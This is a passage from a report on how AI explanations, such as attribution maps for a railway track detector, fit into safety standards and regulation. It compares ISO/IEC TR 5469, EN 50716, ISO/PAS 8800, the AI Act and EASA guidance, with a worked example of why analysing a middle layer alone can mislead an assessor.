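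The report also lists points to consider when evaluating explanations, which an assessor could use as questions. The right-hand column below applies them to safe.trAIn's attribution maps for the track detector.

| Question | Answer for the attribution maps |
| --- | --- |
| Is there enough information about the system? | Only about one component and the images examined |
| Can the intended recipient understand it? | Partly: Röhrig found that the meaning depended on subjective interpretation |
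| Is it correct, complete and reproducible? | A program can reproduce a gradient map exactly, but the map is not complete |
| Is it adequate for the confidence required? | Not shown, because nobody measured how often the maps reveal a faulty detector |

ISO and IEC envisage that sufficiently explainable AI could one day be assured for safety in much the same way as conventional software. For now, they consider it impractical to demand a sufficient explanation from every AI system that existing safety standards cannot fully cover. They suggest that heat maps of a network's internal nodes can help with verification and audits, especially when the network does not behave as its developers intended.

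They also set a clear limit. Understanding the middle layers of a deep network "is not alone sufficient for justifying safe behaviour", because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. Suppose an analysis shows correctly that a middle layer measures how much an outline resembles a person (o) and how reflective the clothing is (v). A later layer, which nobody has analysed, reports a person if

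o + v − 1.2 > 0.

A person in a vest, with o = 0.9 and v = 0.9, scores 0.6, and the detector reports them. A person in a dark coat, with o = 0.9 and v = 0.1, scores −0.2, and the detector misses them. An assessor who saw only the analysis of the middle layer would have been wrongly reassured, because that layer detected both outlines equally well.

Ordinary safety cases also consist of partial evidence, and nobody rejects a component test because it covers only one component. But engineers specify how conventional components interact and then test the combination, whereas the layers of a network usually have no such specification. The supplier could reduce this problem by tracing a feature's influence all the way to the output, as ablation does.

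TR 5469 also mentions a way to benefit from interpretability without anyone having to accept it as evidence. Engineers can study what a network has learned and program that knowledge as traditional software. For example, they might discover that a signal-reading network relies on the colour and position of the lit lamp, and write explicit rules for both. An assessor could then examine the rules under EN 50716 as ordinary code, regardless of how the engineers found them. This approach is much less promising for detecting people.

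ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is to have three parts. The first, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024, will contain requirements. These could matter more to assessors than the advice in TR 5469. The second, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, will give guidance on AI inside safety functions and on conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. The third gives examples, and the comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

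A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), describes methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives. A rail supplier could cite either specification when justifying a method under clause 4.9 of EN 50716. An international standard would show that experts outside the company considered the method useful, but the supplier would still need evidence that the method works on its own detector.

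### Cars, aircraft and the person who needs the explanation

Road vehicles and aircraft are in a similar legal position to trains. Their main product laws are also listed in Section B of the AI Act's annex, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain acts under those laws. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to more articles of aviation law.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) applies the car industry's functional safety standards, the ISO 26262 series, to AI. It sets requirements for conformity, but EU law does not oblige manufacturers to use it. Any requirement for explanation therefore binds only companies that claim conformity or have promised it to a customer.

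Aviation guidance has gone further in identifying who needs an explanation. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, separates explanations for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators from those for pilots and other users. Applicants should identify the people who need explanations and document how they will meet those needs. Because the paper is guidance, EASA recommends explanations but does not legally require them. EUROCAE and SAE, two aerospace standards organisations, have also been working on ED-324/ARP6983, a development standard for learned components.

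| Document | Is an explanation required? | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 50716 with draft A1 | No | – |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency is required, but reaches trains only through future railway rules | Users of the system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, but it describes explanations as useful | Developers, auditors and incident investigators |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No, it describes methods | Any stakeholder |
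| EASA concept paper | Recommended | Engineers, certifiers, investigators and users |

EASA's approach would suit railways, where control-centre staff and assessors also need different explanations. Accident investigators are a third group, and can spend weeks on one recorded encounter. If a supplier and an assessor agreed which question the analysis should answer before the network was trained, the supplier could plan the analysis and the tests needed to check the answer.
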